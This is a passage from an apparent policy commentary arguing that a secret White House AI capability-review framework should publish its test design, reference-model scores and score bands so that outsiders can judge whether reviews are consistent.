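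Those reasons justify hiding the questions much better than they justify hiding the whole framework. Customers, researchers and smaller developers can't tell whether officials are applying the rules consistently, as Campus Technology also notes. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out on the day of the meeting that a company that missed the briefing has to decide whether to volunteer for a review without knowing its terms. The criticism has come from both left and right. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four Democratic colleagues complained of opaque standards in a letter (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework.

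Tests with secret questions can produce comparable results. School examiners keep an exam paper secret until the day, but they publish the syllabus and give every pupil the same paper. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, publishes its criteria and certificates, but the laboratories' detailed reports stay confidential. Gray Swan and MLCommons also publish results from private prompts. In each case, outsiders know what kind of test it was and who got which result.

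The White House framework provides neither. If the government reviews two models and their developers release both, outsiders cannot tell whether one scored far below the threshold and the other just under it, whether officials changed the threshold between the two reviews, or whether one developer released a model that exceeded it, which developers can do because the framework is voluntary.

The government could fix much of this without releasing any questions. It could publish the number and type of tasks, the attempts allowed, the tools the model had, the scoring rule and the date of the test version. It could also run a few freely downloadable models through the secret test and publish their scores. Outsiders can't tell much from a score of 62% alone, but if a familiar downloadable model scored 58% on the same version, they could examine that model to judge what the scores mean. When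 the questions become too easy to be dangerous, officials could release them so researchers can look for mistakes.

Publishing a ranking of models by hacking ability would show criminals which one is most worth jailbreaking or stealing. Officials could reveal less by publishing broad bands instead of exact scores, and could delay the results until a developer had strengthened its safeguards. To measure susceptibility too, the government would have to attack those safeguards with a stated budget and report how often the attacks succeeded.
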